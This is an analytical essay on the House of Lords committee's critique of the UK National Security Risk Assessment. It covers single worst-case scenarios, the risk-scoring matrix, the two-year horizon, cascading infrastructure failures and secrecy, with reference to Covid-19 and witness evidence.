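# The Lords Committee's Critique of the UK National Security Risk Assessment

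## How the UK assessed national risks, and why the Lords examined it

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the British government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK and its interests overseas, from flooding and pandemics to terrorism and wars abroad. Officials, ministers and local emergency planners use it to decide what to prepare for. In December 2021 a select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that the NSRA was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". Officials had finished the edition then in force at the end of 2019, weeks before the UK confirmed its first cases of Covid-19.

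### What the assessment was for

The government has assessed national risks in roughly this form since about 2005. Before that, people at a meeting about emergencies would "empty their brains of every conceivable horrible situation", Roger Hargreaves told the inquiry's first session (House of Lords, *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning*, transcript, 2020). Hargreaves directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the NSRA at the time.

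Until 2019 the secretariat produced two documents. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years. The NSRA looked twenty years ahead at wider threats, including events abroad, and sorted them into three tiers. HM Government's *Fact Sheet 2* lists an influenza pandemic in the top tier. The 2019 edition merged the two documents because, Hargreaves explained, a council's emergency planner has to deal with both attacks and accidents, and two registers with different methods made them hard to compare. The merged assessment looked only two years ahead, and officials revised it every two years.

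The assessment was meant to help people plan. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019), parts of which the public inquiry into Covid-19 later released, illustrates this with made-up numbers. If a terrorist attack could cause 400 casualties, an industrial accident 200, public disorder 50 and a flood 1,000, planners need the capacity to treat 1,000 people, whatever the cause. The government could therefore accept a list that left out many risks, because the capacity planned for a flood would also be of some use in a disaster that nobody had thought of.

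### How departments made the 2019 edition

Each department looked for risks in its own field. To add one, it had to put a case, with sources, to a steering group chaired by the secretariat. An undated Cabinet Office methodology, evidently for the 2019 round and published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set out the thresholds. An accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. (The methodology also gives this as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times too small.) For an attack, the department needed credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability, and that the UK was vulnerable. The steering group could also reject a scenario if a likelier one had much the same consequences. Hargreaves described a large meteor strike as a case "right at the cusp", which officials left out because they could not usefully assess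 it or plan for it.

The department then wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, the single version of the risk that everyone would score. The committee, drawing on evidence from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, described this as a subjective judgement that falls between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) defines it as the worst plausible version of the risk, once officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. The two definitions differ slightly, and apart from the 1 in 100,000 floor, neither sets a threshold for when a scenario is too unlikely to use.

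The scenario was sensibly designed to stop officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. It suits acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a gas pipeline explosion, better than chronic risks such as modern slavery, which build or persist over years. Because chronic risks do not happen on a particular day, departments had to describe them as an increase over a set period. By June 2025, HM Government was describing the NSRA as an assessment of acute risks (*UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response*, 2025).

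Expert groups then reviewed the assessments. The methodology lists ten groups, on subjects such as cyber attack, natural hazards, economics and behavioural science. Hargreaves told the committee that these groups challenged all the likelihood and impact assessments, but the methodology reserves them for "the most cross-cutting risks". It is therefore unclear how much outside challenge an ordinary risk received. Hargreaves also conceded that officials chose the experts, with the usual danger of choosing people who share their views, and called independent challenge "probably our highest priority for the next round".

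After the review, the department filled in a template with figures for impacts such as deaths, evacuations, costs and lost services, and the secretariat turned the figures into scores. The department's chief scientific adviser checked the result. Vallance, the deputy national security advisers, and committees of officials and ministers then signed off the full set of risk assessments.

Hargreaves insisted that the assessment was technocratic and that politics entered only afterwards, when ministers decided what to spend. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a committee member and former minister, replied that any minister ought to see their department's return before it was sent; Hargreaves was "pretty sure" that secretaries of state did. The government's chief scientific advisers gave their approval despite reservations. Vallance said in the House of Lords' *Risk assessment and risk planning* (2021)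 that they had raised concerns about the method in 2019, too late to change that year's edition.

The finished NSRA covered about 130 risks. A lead government department was responsible for assessing and planning for each one. Officials held the material at two classifications, Secret and the lower Official-Sensitive. Local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils, health bodies and others to plan for emergencies in each area, received the Official-Sensitive material.

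The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of the NSRA. The register that followed the 2019 assessment was published on 18 December 2020, about a year later. Hargreaves said that the overwhelming majority of the 130 risks appeared in both. The register's compilers grouped these risks under 38 headings, partly because some were sensitive, and plotted each heading at the average position of its risks. Readers therefore could not see where each risk stood, and the averaging could hide a severe risk among milder ones.

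### Two scores and a grid

The assessment scored every risk from one to five for likelihood and for impact, and the two scores determined the risk's place on a grid called the likelihood-impact matrix. Both scales were logarithmic. According to the House of Lords report, each extra point meant a tenfold increase, so a risk with a likelihood score of five would be 10,000 times as likely as a risk with a score of one.

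The government's published figures do not agree. In the 2020 register, HM Government explained that each likelihood column was five times the one before it, which makes the full range 625-fold. The current scale fits this too: in HM Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) a score of four covers likelihoods from 5 to 25 per cent, a band whose top is five times its bottom. For impact, the multiple depends on the kind of harm. These are the register's indicative bands for two of them:

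| Impact level | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | under £10 million |
| 2 | 9 to 40 | £10 million to £100 million |
| 3 | 41 to 200 | £100 million to £1 billion |
| 4 | 201 to 1,000 | £1 billion to £10 billion |
| 5 | more than 1,000 | more than £10 billion |

A tenfold step is therefore right for money, and a step of about fivefold for deaths. The committee took its account of likelihood from private correspondence with the Cabinet Office, so perhaps the classified edition used a different scale from the public one, or somebody made a mistake. The fivefold step in likelihood is better documented. The discrepancy matters to anyone reading the grid, because a gap of two points means 25 times as likely with fivefold steps and 100 times as likely with tenfold steps. The table also shows that the top band has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people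 and one that killed 200,000 would both fall in it.

Departments estimated the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from past data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, officials assessed the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combined the three into one percentage so that attacks could be plotted on the same grid as accidents and natural hazards.

Impact had seven dimensions:

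- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries and evacuations
- behavioural impacts, such as public outrage or changes in how people act
- essential services, such as transport, energy, water and health care
- economic damage
- environmental damage
- security, including the effect on policing and the courts
- international relations

Officials scored each dimension, including deaths and public outrage, from zero to five and combined the scores into one overall figure.

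People at the top of the process plainly had reservations about the risk matrix. In their foreword to the 2019 NSRA, Vallance and the deputy national security adviser, Madeleine Alessandri, asked readers to concentrate on planning rather than on "where specific risks fall on the matrix". Yet the methodology still relied on the matrix to separate the red risks, which were likely to need plans of their own, from those that general preparations could cover.

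### The inquiry

Lord Rees of Ludlow, the Astronomer Royal and co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, proposed the inquiry in July 2020. In the House of Lords' *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020), Rees called Covid-19 "a wake-up call". The risk register had badly underestimated what a new virus could do, and Rees suspected the same complacency about other disasters that had not yet happened on such a scale, including a breakdown of the electricity grid, a cyber attack on the internet and an engineered disease. Several of these are cascading risks, in which one failure causes others in systems that depend on it. Rees argued for more spending by analogy with an insurance premium, based on the likelihood of such events multiplied by the damage they would do. He put the sum worth spending each year at "billions or tens of billions", without showing the calculation,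 and described current spending as "peanuts" by comparison.

Earl Howe, one of the peers choosing between proposals, advised Rees to avoid the handling of Covid-19, which other inquiries were already covering, and Rees agreed. The House approved the subject that month, along with one other, from 24 proposals (Hansard, 2020). On 15 October 2020 the Lords appointed a committee of twelve, chaired by Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, to examine risk assessment and planning for "disruptive national hazards".

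Many of the members already knew the field. Lord Mair was an emeritus professor of civil engineering, Lord Browne was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Lord Arbuthnot chaired and owned Electricity Resilience Ltd. Rees also sat on the committee. This gave the inquiry expertise, but it also meant that several members had concluded long before hearing evidence that governments give extreme risks too little attention.

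Between 25 November 2020 and 23 June 2021 the committee heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, and received 99 written submissions. It started with central government, then examined artificial intelligence, biosecurity, infrastructure, and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. SJ Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge centre that Rees had co-founded, gave evidence on technological risk. According to CSER's summary, Beard objected to the NSRA's short horizon and closed process. Lord O'Shaughnessy had earlier asked Hargreaves how officials could assess something without precedent, such as the risk from AI. Hargreaves answered that some of the 130 scenarios had never happened and that officials looked at trends and academic work as well as history, but admitted to "a tendency to think about what has happened before".

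In June 2021, the last month of hearings, the members read the Official-Sensitive version of the NSRA. They used it to check their conclusions, but they based the report on the evidence they had received and did not discuss the NSRA's contents. Readers could not verify that check when the report came out on 3 December 2021. The Covid-19 inquiry has since released extracts that allow outsiders to repeat part of it.

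### The "gold standard" and the pandemic

The confidence that the committee had in mind was real. In November 2020, eight months after the first national lockdown began, Hargreaves, then six weeks into the job, told the committee's first session that governments across the world regarded the NSRA as "a gold standard when it comes to the assessment of risk". The remark shows how well this belief had survived the early months of the pandemic. Outsiders had shared it. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international comparison, ranked the UK second for its health security capabilities.

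The country was nevertheless unprepared, and some officials had known it. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe one. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry, later found that all four governments of the UK had relied in early 2020 partly on "misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared for a pandemic", Civil Service World reported in *Covid Inquiry*. When the Lords debated the committee's report, Lord Arbuthnot said that the chaotic first response had exposed "complacency", which led Rees to ask for an inquiry, according to Hansard.

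But the UK's lack of preparedness does not by itself show that the NSRA was flawed. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the government's list, and Hargreaves said that any emergency planner in the country would have named it as their greatest worry. On that view, the warning was sound and the failure lay with those who did too little about it. Exercise Cygnus also fits that view. To fault the assessment, the committee had to show that the NSRA's method had misdirected planners. The scenario was the obvious place to look, because officials had prepared for influenza and the virus that arrived was a coronavirus.

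## Single scenarios, uncertain scores and a two-year window

### What one worst case left out

In the 2017 register, the last before the Covid-19 pandemic, officials estimated that pandemic influenza could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in the UK, and that an emerging infectious disease such as SARS could kill up to 100. The influenza range was the same as in the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* of 2015. In January 2023, according to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot compared the estimate of up to 100 deaths with the 211,000 people who had died of Covid-19 by then.

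The comparison is slightly unfair. Lord Arbuthnot presented the 100 deaths as the government's estimate for a coronavirus pandemic, but the figure came from a scenario without a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released an internal version of that scenario, modelled on MERS, a coronavirus that had mostly infected patients' close contacts and health workers. In it, the health service notices a cluster of similar illnesses, and infection control contains the outbreak. The 211,000 deaths also fall well inside the influenza range, so anyone who had prepared for the worst influenza case had prepared for more deaths than Covid-19 caused.

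Officials therefore had one scenario for a disease that spread everywhere and another for a new coronavirus, but none that combined the two. Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that the country had ended up "in a spot, essentially, between those two risks". The influenza plans assumed that people who spread the disease would have symptoms and that a vaccine would arrive within four to six months. Nobody had considered lockdowns or border closures a suitable response to the expected pandemic. Hargreaves added that no significant group of experts had warned about coronaviruses and been ignored.

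The department nevertheless acknowledged in the same internal document that a new airborne disease could spread continuously from person to person, and gave this as the reason infection control mattered so much. But it could score only one version of the risk, and it scored the contained one. This is better evidence for the committee's complaint than the contrast between 100 and 211,000, and it became public only after the committee had reported.

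The choice of scenario also determined the other estimates. In a costing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials noted that the World Bank had assumed a pandemic would cut travel by 20 per cent for a year. They reduced this to between 5 and 10 per cent for a "lesser emerging disease", which gave a loss of about £7 billion. They expected 5,000 people of working age to fall ill for a week or two, at a cost of about £3.5 million in lost hours. These sums are reasonable for an outbreak that stays small, but they do not show how fast the costs would grow if containment failed.

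The influenza scenario had the opposite weakness, because it was so severe and exact. In another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials calculated that 1,312,000 people would need hospital treatment and 820,000 would die. These figures imply that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die. Applied to a population of 60 million, the same rates give 750,000 deaths, which is probably where the public figure came from. Real pandemics vary much more than this. In the 2010 register, HM Government acknowledged that swine flu had fallen short of the planned worst case, and that the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century had differed in severity. Officials showed such variation on an undated sheet about pandemic influenza, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), where they plotted an upper and a lower range beside the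 worst case.

Two former chief scientific advisers wanted the assessment to cover more of the possible outcomes for each risk. Sir Mark Walport suggested to the House of Lords committee that officials use several scenarios within each risk. While in office, he had started a set of guidance papers for SAGE, the group that gives ministers scientific advice in an emergency. The papers included a new infection more like smallpox, with a much higher death rate than Covid-19, so scientists in government were already considering a wider range of diseases than the register showed. Sir John Beddington, Walport's predecessor, proposed keeping a single point on the matrix for each risk and then expanding it to show the range of possible outcomes.

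The third adviser, Vallance, was more cautious. The committee reported that all three had suggested a need for multiple scenarios, but Vallance had told the House of Lords only that officials should examine "whether more than one scenario is needed". Another witness at that session, Charlotte Watts of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, said her team had drawn up best, worst and middling scenarios for the course of Covid-19 abroad and tested the assumptions on outside experts.

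The committee recommended using several scenarios, "not just" the reasonable worst case, where a risk could take different forms. There was little disagreement in principle. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review*, the secretariat had itself asked outside engineers whether to plan for "pandemic influenza" or for multiple pandemic scenarios.

The harder problem is how many scenarios planners can use. Hargreaves said that a very precise scenario makes it hard for people to change course when events turn out differently, while a very general one slows planning down. Three scenarios for each of 130 risks would mean 390 assessments, and the committee had already complained that the NSRA was too long to be useful. David Blagden, another witness, told the inquiry that such lists grow because their compilers do not want to be proved wrong. The same worry could easily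 lead them to keep adding scenarios.

An extra scenario is worth adding if it would change what people prepare. A milder influenza mostly requires the same preparations on a smaller scale, with fewer beds, doses and burials. But a disease that spreads before people feel ill requires mass testing and the isolation of people who seem healthy. By that test, the 2017 register needed one more disease scenario, while many of the other risks may have needed no extra scenarios.

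### How much the scores could bear

Each scenario then received its two scores. The committee objected that the uncertainty in the likelihood score could span "at least an order of magnitude", a factor of ten, particularly for malicious acts. Likelihood on the register's scale rises fivefold from one column to the next, so a tenfold range is nearly one and a half columns wide. A risk that uncertain could belong in two or three of the five columns, but the grid shows it as a single point.

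Attacks are harder to score than floods because attackers can change their plans, whereas hydrologists have records of how often rivers reach a given height. Hargreaves acknowledged that past behaviour is a poor guide to an attacker's future intentions. Vallance was concerned that officials also graded malicious and non-malicious risks differently, which could skew planning and funding when the two appeared side by side.

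The likelihood of natural hazards can be uncertain too. Lord Arbuthnot said in the 2023 debate that the government used to treat a solar storm on the scale of the 1859 Carrington Event as a one-in-100-year risk, but changed this to one in 200 years because no such storm had struck for more than a century. He called this "an odd approach to probability".

If such storms arrive at random, the chance of going 150 years without one is about 22 per cent at an average rate of one a century, and about 47 per cent at one every two centuries. The long quiet spell therefore favours the lower estimate, but only by about two to one, and the near miss in July 2012 that Beddington described to the committee should count as some evidence for the higher one. The episode shows how little evidence a likelihood estimate can rest on. It also shows an advantage of a coarse grid, because a risk will often stay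 in the same column when its likelihood is halved.

It is less certain that the matrix gave people false confidence. Vallance said that it "can certainly draw the eye in the wrong place", and that the chief scientific advisers had worried that officials would read funding priorities straight off the coloured boxes. Lord Mair had the impression that people took a risk's position "as gospel", but Vallance knew of no examples. Beddington thought that a look back at the register would show that spending correlated poorly with the level of risk. If he is right, spending did not closely follow the matrix, so the matrix cannot have misdirected much money.

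The committee concluded that the matrix "may be misleading", and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion. Beddington was "pretty content" with the basic idea and thought officials estimated likelihood reasonably well. A review he commissioned while in office had produced an alternative that was too complicated to adopt. Watts thought the matrix was useful because, without it, departments would concentrate on immediate problems and forget about unlikely disasters.

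Beddington objected mainly to the impact score, which officials produced by averaging the scores for different kinds of harm. He said the average "is not that meaningful". Suppose that an event scores five on one of the seven dimensions and one on each of the other six. Its plain average is 11 divided by 7, or about 1.6. An event that scores two on every dimension averages 2.0, so it ranks as worse. Yet on the published bands, if deaths alone set the score for human welfare, the first event could kill more than 1,000 people and the second as few as nine.

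The example is extreme, since an event that killed thousands would rarely leave the other dimensions at one, but the same arithmetic affects ordinary cases. Raising one dimension from four to five adds only a seventh of a point to the average, even though the economic loss might rise from £2 billion to £50 billion. Beddington's own example was a major electricity failure, which scored slightly lower on impact than the pandemic.

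Using the highest of the seven scores would rank the first event higher, but it would also move every risk with a single five to the top of the grid. A hospital planner and a Treasury official need different information, and no single number can provide both. When asked for one recommendation to put to the government, Beddington therefore said it should separate the kinds of impact and publish how much each could vary. This would have taken little extra work, because officials already scored each kind separately.

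### How far ahead to look

Both scores applied to a much shorter period than before. The 2010 NSRA covered 20 years, but its three tiers set priorities for only the next five, according to the UK Government's *National Security Risk Assessment* fact sheet (2010). The 2015 edition kept both periods. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2017) covered five years. Resilience First (2021), a network that promotes business resilience, noted in its review that the register's 2020 successor, which followed the merged assessment, covered only two.

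Hargreaves gave Lord Rees several reasons for the change. Forecasts become less certain as they reach further ahead, so a shorter period lets officials describe a risk in more detail, which helps planners decide what to prepare for. Most emergency plans can improve a great deal within two years, or within months if the assessment suddenly changes. Hargreaves thought two years was a compromise between the short period that suits attacks and the longer one that suits natural hazards. Officials also described longer-term trends in the text accompanying each risk.

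Rees was not persuaded, arguing that protective clothing may be worth buying even if the chance of a pandemic is below 5 per cent a year, because it can be stored for ten years. Vallance later went further, saying that a future pandemic was inevitable and only its date was unknown, so "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer".

Some simple sums, with invented probabilities, show where this criticism holds. A risk with a constant 1 per cent chance of happening each year has a 2.0 per cent chance of happening within two years, 4.9 per cent within five and 14.0 per cent within fifteen. A risk with a constant 0.1 per cent annual chance rises from 0.2 per cent over two years to 1.5 per cent over fifteen. The first risk is about ten times as likely as the second over two years and still more than nine times as likely over fifteen. Longer periods raise all steady, rare risks by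 nearly the same proportion, so their order does not change.

A longer window therefore does little to correct the neglect of rare but steady risks, one of the committee's main complaints. It does help answer Rees's question of whether a particular precaution is worth buying. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of needing the protective clothing is about 10 per cent over two years and 40 per cent over ten. The right period for that decision is the life of the stockpile. Hargreaves replied that planners were free to look further ahead and often did, as with the equipment the government stores for major floods.

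The short window does not explain the misjudgement over Covid-19 either. In 2017, officials were looking five years ahead when they wrote that an emerging disease might kill up to 100 people. Looking fifteen years ahead would have raised the likelihood they gave that contained outbreak, but not the number of deaths.

The window matters most when a probability is changing. Suppose that a third risk starts at 0.2 per cent a year and doubles annually:

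| Annual probability | Chance within two years | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% every year | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.2% in the first year, then doubling annually | 0.6% | 6.1% |

The growing risk is less than a third as likely as the steady 1 per cent risk over two years, but it is the most likely of the three over five years. Rees was thinking of cyber attacks and engineered diseases when he raised this with Hargreaves and again with Beddington, who agreed that the assessment should include such trends. Beddington added that climate change makes heat more likely and heavy snow less likely.

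A research programme on digital identity at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, used the term "velocity of a risk" for how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely. In written evidence to the committee, it called the failure to recognise this velocity "a significant blind spot" and recommended that officials assess it as well as the risk itself. Airmic, an association of insurance and risk managers, made the related point that companies relying on an old edition of the register are measuring themselves against conditions that have already changed.

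Airmic's complaint is about how often officials revise a score, which is separate from how far ahead they look. If a risk doubles every year, it is four times as likely by the end of a two-year cycle, nearly enough to move it a full column on the grid. Officials could correct this by revising the score more often. They would not need a long forecast, which helps because Hargreaves's argument about uncertainty is strongest for fast-changing risks, where nobody knows how long the trend will continue. The committee wanted both a longer window and more frequent revision, and the second is easier to defend. Gideon Henderson, the environment department's chief scientific adviser, supported continuous assessment but warned against dropping the fixed deadlines, because deadlines force people to act.

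Chronic risks also fit the two-year window badly. Antimicrobial resistance, in which germs evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them, does its damage over decades, so a two-year assessment captures only a small part of it. Hargreaves said that the government had deliberately left climate change and antimicrobial resistance to long-term policy, with a separate climate risk assessment and a five-year action plan on resistance. The NSRA covered their sudden effects, such as floods, heatwaves and wildfires.

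This is a reasonable division of labour, provided that somebody compares the two sides. Lord Triesman doubted that the line was so clear, because the climate might pass a tipping point quite soon and turn a policy problem into an emergency. Henderson noted in June 2021 that the latest climate assessment contained well-known chronic risks that were missing from the risk register. A minister using the register to compare dangers would not have seen them there. Hargreaves told the committee that the boundary was a choice that "could be made differently".

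## Cascading risks and secrecy

### Links that nobody owned

Officials separated connected problems within the NSRA as well as between it and long-term policy. Each of the 130 risks had its own entry and its own lead government department. Witnesses told the House of Lords committee that this was the simplest way to make somebody responsible for each risk, but that almost every risk affected several departments.

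Hargreaves defended the arrangement in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), the transcript of the committee's first session. A lead department had to consult every other department with an interest in the risk. For pandemic influenza, health officials would ask the transport department about the effects on transport and the business department about the effects on companies. The secretariat acted as referee, but it could not compel departments to plan together and did not formally audit their plans. Hargreaves said it tracked some plans very closely and "others less so".

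Charlotte Pickles, director of the think tank Reform, told the House of Lords committee that the Department for Education had no specific policy for a pandemic, although the government's own worst case had half the population falling ill. Schools would have lost many teachers for a time even if nobody had ordered them to close. Ministry of Defence witnesses described an exercise that combined Covid-19 with Brexit, in which departments seemed to plan alone, without understanding where they would need one another's help. Both examples concern plans departments made after the assessment, so they show how departments used the NSRA rather than any error in its scores.

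The scores partly accounted for knock-on effects. Disruption to essential services was one of the seven dimensions of impact, so a department describing a flood also had to estimate the loss of power, water and transport. But other departments oversaw those networks, and the estimate appeared only in the entry for the flood.

Simon Harwood, director of defence and security at Cranfield University, used satellite navigation to explain the problem in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of 27 January. A hostile state's weapon or a solar storm could knock out the GPS satellites. Either would disrupt the stock exchange, cash machines and card payments, but the assessment treated the two causes as separate risks.

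No entry therefore gives the overall chance of losing GPS. If five unrelated events could each disable it, and each had a 1 per cent chance of happening within two years, the chance of at least one happening would be 4.9 per cent. This is nearly five times the figure in any single entry, a difference of almost a full column on the grid.

Separate entries also don't show what happens when emergencies coincide. In the Cabinet Office's made-up example, planners with capacity for 1,000 flood casualties could not also treat 200 from an industrial accident. If the two events were unrelated, planners could reasonably ignore the chance of both happening at once. But a flood could cause the accident by damaging a chemical works, which would leave them 200 places short.

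### How far failures spread

Jim Hall, professor of climate and environmental risks at Oxford, had tried to measure how failures spread. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of 17 March, he explained that the researchers map the assets in power, transport, communications and water networks, then use computers to model the flows along each network and the connections between them. They test the model systematically to find the weak points where a breakdown would do the most damage. In work with the National Infrastructure Commission, which then advised the government, they found that 40 per cent of the electricity failures they tested caused failures in other infrastructure.

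Hall did not tell the committee the number or size of the failures the researchers had tested. The 40 per cent is a share of simulated failures, so it does not give the chance that a real power cut will spread. Small faults are presumably much more common than large ones, so the real share could be far lower.

An analysis for the Environment Agency found that about 15 per cent of homes are at risk of flooding, but 60 per cent depend on infrastructure that is at risk. So at least 45 per cent of homes are outside the flood risk areas but could still lose a service because of a flood. They would not all lose it at once, since no single flood covers the whole country. But a planner who counted only the homes that might flood would miss at least three-quarters of those that depend on vulnerable infrastructure.

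A disruption can also start somewhere that no department is watching. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began a 39-day eruption. Because ash can damage aircraft engines, authorities closed 300 airports in 12 European countries between 15 and 21 April. According to the House of Lords report, the closures affected 7 million customers and cost the airline industry $1.7 billion. Neither the 2008 register nor the 2010 edition, published the month before the eruption, mentioned volcanoes. Beddington, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser at the time, told the committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland".

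The committee discussed the eruption alongside "black swans", events that are nearly impossible to foresee. The eruption is a poor example because Icelandic volcanoes erupt often. More likely, departments missed the risk because each searched its own field, and a foreign volcano that grounds British flights does not clearly belong to any of them. When the volcano erupted, the government needed two lead departments, Transport and the Foreign Office.

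The eruption also shows the limits of the Cabinet Office's argument that preparing for one disaster helps with another. Hospital beds and flood defences do not help when airspace is closed. Officials later added volcanic eruptions to the register, but the committee found that the 2020 edition still focused on Iceland.

Ian Lisk chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that reviews parts of the NSRA. Lisk accepted that the eruption had been a "wake-up call", but said that tracing a chain from bad weather to flooding to everything that flooding might affect was "not a nut that any country has cracked". That is a good reason not to expect the NSRA to predict how a disaster will unfold, but a less convincing one for leaving the links out. Hall's models showed which networks depended on which. Hall acknowledged that they were imperfect, but thought that even simple models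 could teach planners something. Officials could have recorded the known dependencies without forecasting the whole chain.

### Who could see the assessment

A more basic difficulty for Lisk's partnership was that some member agencies lacked the security clearance to read the more classified material, so they could not review the whole process.

The House of Lords committee counted nine expert groups, including the partnership. The methodology that the Covid-19 inquiry later released listed ten. Details of the groups, including their membership, were not readily available, so outsiders could not tell whether the right specialists were taking part or whether the same people had been reviewing the assessment for years.

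Researchers at Nottingham Trent University complained in written evidence to the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that they could not see the latest NSRA. They also thought that officials consulted too narrow a range of experts. In their view, the experts consulted knew the risks in their own fields, but the process also needed emergency planning specialists who could consider several events happening together.

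Other academics were more satisfied. Hall told the House of Lords committee that the country did "pretty well" at using its experts, and Tim Watson, who directed a cyber security centre at the University of Warwick, also thought that the government used them well. But the government regularly consulted both of them. Hall conceded that he might be one of the "usual suspects", and Watson warned that relying on such people risks groupthink, because people who get on tend to agree.

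Hargreaves shared the concern about outside challenge and expected it to be a priority for the next round. He told the House of Lords committee that officials were considering letting experts volunteer information, instead of relying only on groups they had picked. But he worried about being overwhelmed, and said officials could not "just open the floodgates" to everybody with a passing interest in a risk. With 130 risks, even 20 submissions on each would give officials 2,600 to read. That workload is a good reason to limit how many comments officials must answer, but it does not justify limiting who can read the assessment.

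Hargreaves also thought that outside contributions added little where scientists already agreed. The pandemic is a difficult case for this view, because he told the same session that there had been "absolute consensus" about planning for influenza. When everyone inside the process agrees, an outsider may be the only person likely to question an assumption.

In 2016, officials rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS in Exercise Alice, according to the House of Lords report. The lessons covered quarantine, self-isolation and protective equipment, all of which mattered in 2020. Public Health England's account of the exercise became public only in October 2021. Anyone who had compared it with the NSRA's scenario of a small, contained outbreak could have asked why the two differed so much. Greater openness might still have changed nothing, since Hargreaves said that no significant group of experts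 had been warning about coronaviruses. But few experts outside government could have known which of the NSRA's assumptions to question.

Local resilience forums had better access, because the government gave them printed copies of the Official-Sensitive version. But Fiona Twycross told the committee that the government often asked the forums to plan without sharing the information it held. The Thames Valley forum and the Hampshire and Isle of Wight forum asked to see plans for dealing with the consequences of attacks. To prepare for an attack on a power station, a local planner needs to know how many homes could lose electricity and for how long, but not who might attack it or how.

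### What needed to be secret

After reading the Official-Sensitive version, the committee concluded that "much of this information does not need to be secret". It gave no examples, so readers cannot check the conclusion, but some indirect evidence supports it. Most of the 130 risks also appeared in the public register. The pandemic papers that the Covid-19 inquiry has released consist largely of estimates of cases, deaths and costs, which would be of little use to an attacker. However, those papers cover only a few risks, and disease is probably one of the easier subjects to be open about.

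The case for secrecy is stronger for malicious threats than for natural hazards. The House of Lords report attributes this argument to Blagden, although its footnote cites evidence from Pickles. On this view, there are good reasons to keep some information about attacks secret, but secrecy about other risks mainly prevents outsiders from testing the government's estimates. Watson told the House of Lords committee, when discussing a flood, that "if I have to deal with it, I do not have to outwit it". Somebody could exploit a published gap in airport security, whereas publishing an estimate of flood damage does not make a flood more likely.

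The distinction becomes less clear when the assessment covers cascading risks. If flooding one electricity substation would cut off a hospital, a water works and a telephone network, that substation is also a good target for an attack. Hall's models are designed to find such weak points. If the NSRA described these links properly, as the committee wanted, officials would have good reason to withhold more of it, even for risks that start with heavy rain.

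Blagden's evidence to the House of Lords committee in January 2021 suggests a better way to decide what to keep secret. He accepted that classified analysis could support the register, and said that nobody should publish vulnerabilities, such as a way to hack a nuclear power station. But he wanted the register itself to remain public so that people could debate it. On this principle, officials could publish each scenario, its likelihood and the evidence for both, while keeping the location of weak points secret. This would work for attacks as well as natural hazards, although officials would have to withhold more of the evidence about attackers.

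Blagden also saw a drawback to publication, because governments are reluctant to name hostile states in public. The 2010 NSRA did not name any. By 2015 the government was willing to call Russia a threat. It still presented China as a commercial partner, although parts of the government knew that the relationship was more complicated. This is an argument for keeping a classified version, where officials can be candid, even if the government publishes most of its contents.

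### Why the public register did not fill the gap

Some businesses knew little about national risks for reasons other than secrecy. Leigh Pomlett, a witness from the supply chain industry, told the House of Lords committee that his organisation and sector "were unaware of the risk register", even though anyone could download the public version. The committee quoted no other witness as saying this, but others had also had little contact with the government. Adam Marshall, a former director general of the British Chambers of Commerce, could not recall central government ever inviting him to discuss risk. Among the committee's witnesses, only the trade association UKHospitality had taken part in such discussions. Marshall said that local discussions had been much stronger.

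The 2020 register was a 140-page PDF on the government's website. Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, doubted that many people knew it existed, and the Cambridge statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter noted the lack of media coverage. Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible, said, "Nobody here is expecting people to go and rummage through GOV.UK".

Publicity alone would not have solved the problem, because the register was meant to serve two audiences. Officials had intended it mainly for local emergency planners, resilience professionals and businesses, and Brooke Rogers, another witness, thought it would need a larger transformation to work as public communication. It did not fully serve specialists either. It showed only the average position of the risks under each heading, and Harwood told the House of Lords committee that the public version probably contained too little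 evidence about the level of threat to support a proper debate. Businesses that looked elsewhere on the government's website found pandemic guidance from 2013 that linked to a checklist from 2011.

About 15 years earlier, the government had tried a simpler approach, sending every household a booklet called *Preparing for Emergencies*. Hargreaves told the House of Lords committee that this "did not land particularly brilliantly". For most people, the advice amounted to calling 999 if there was a fire and telling the police about anything suspicious, which they already knew. He was unsure whether a new campaign to prepare the public would work or "just be a waste of money". The booklet's failure suggests that a public document needs to tell people something new that they can act on, such as how to manage without power for several days.

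The register has since become longer. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is 223 pages long, although officials published a separate guide to it.

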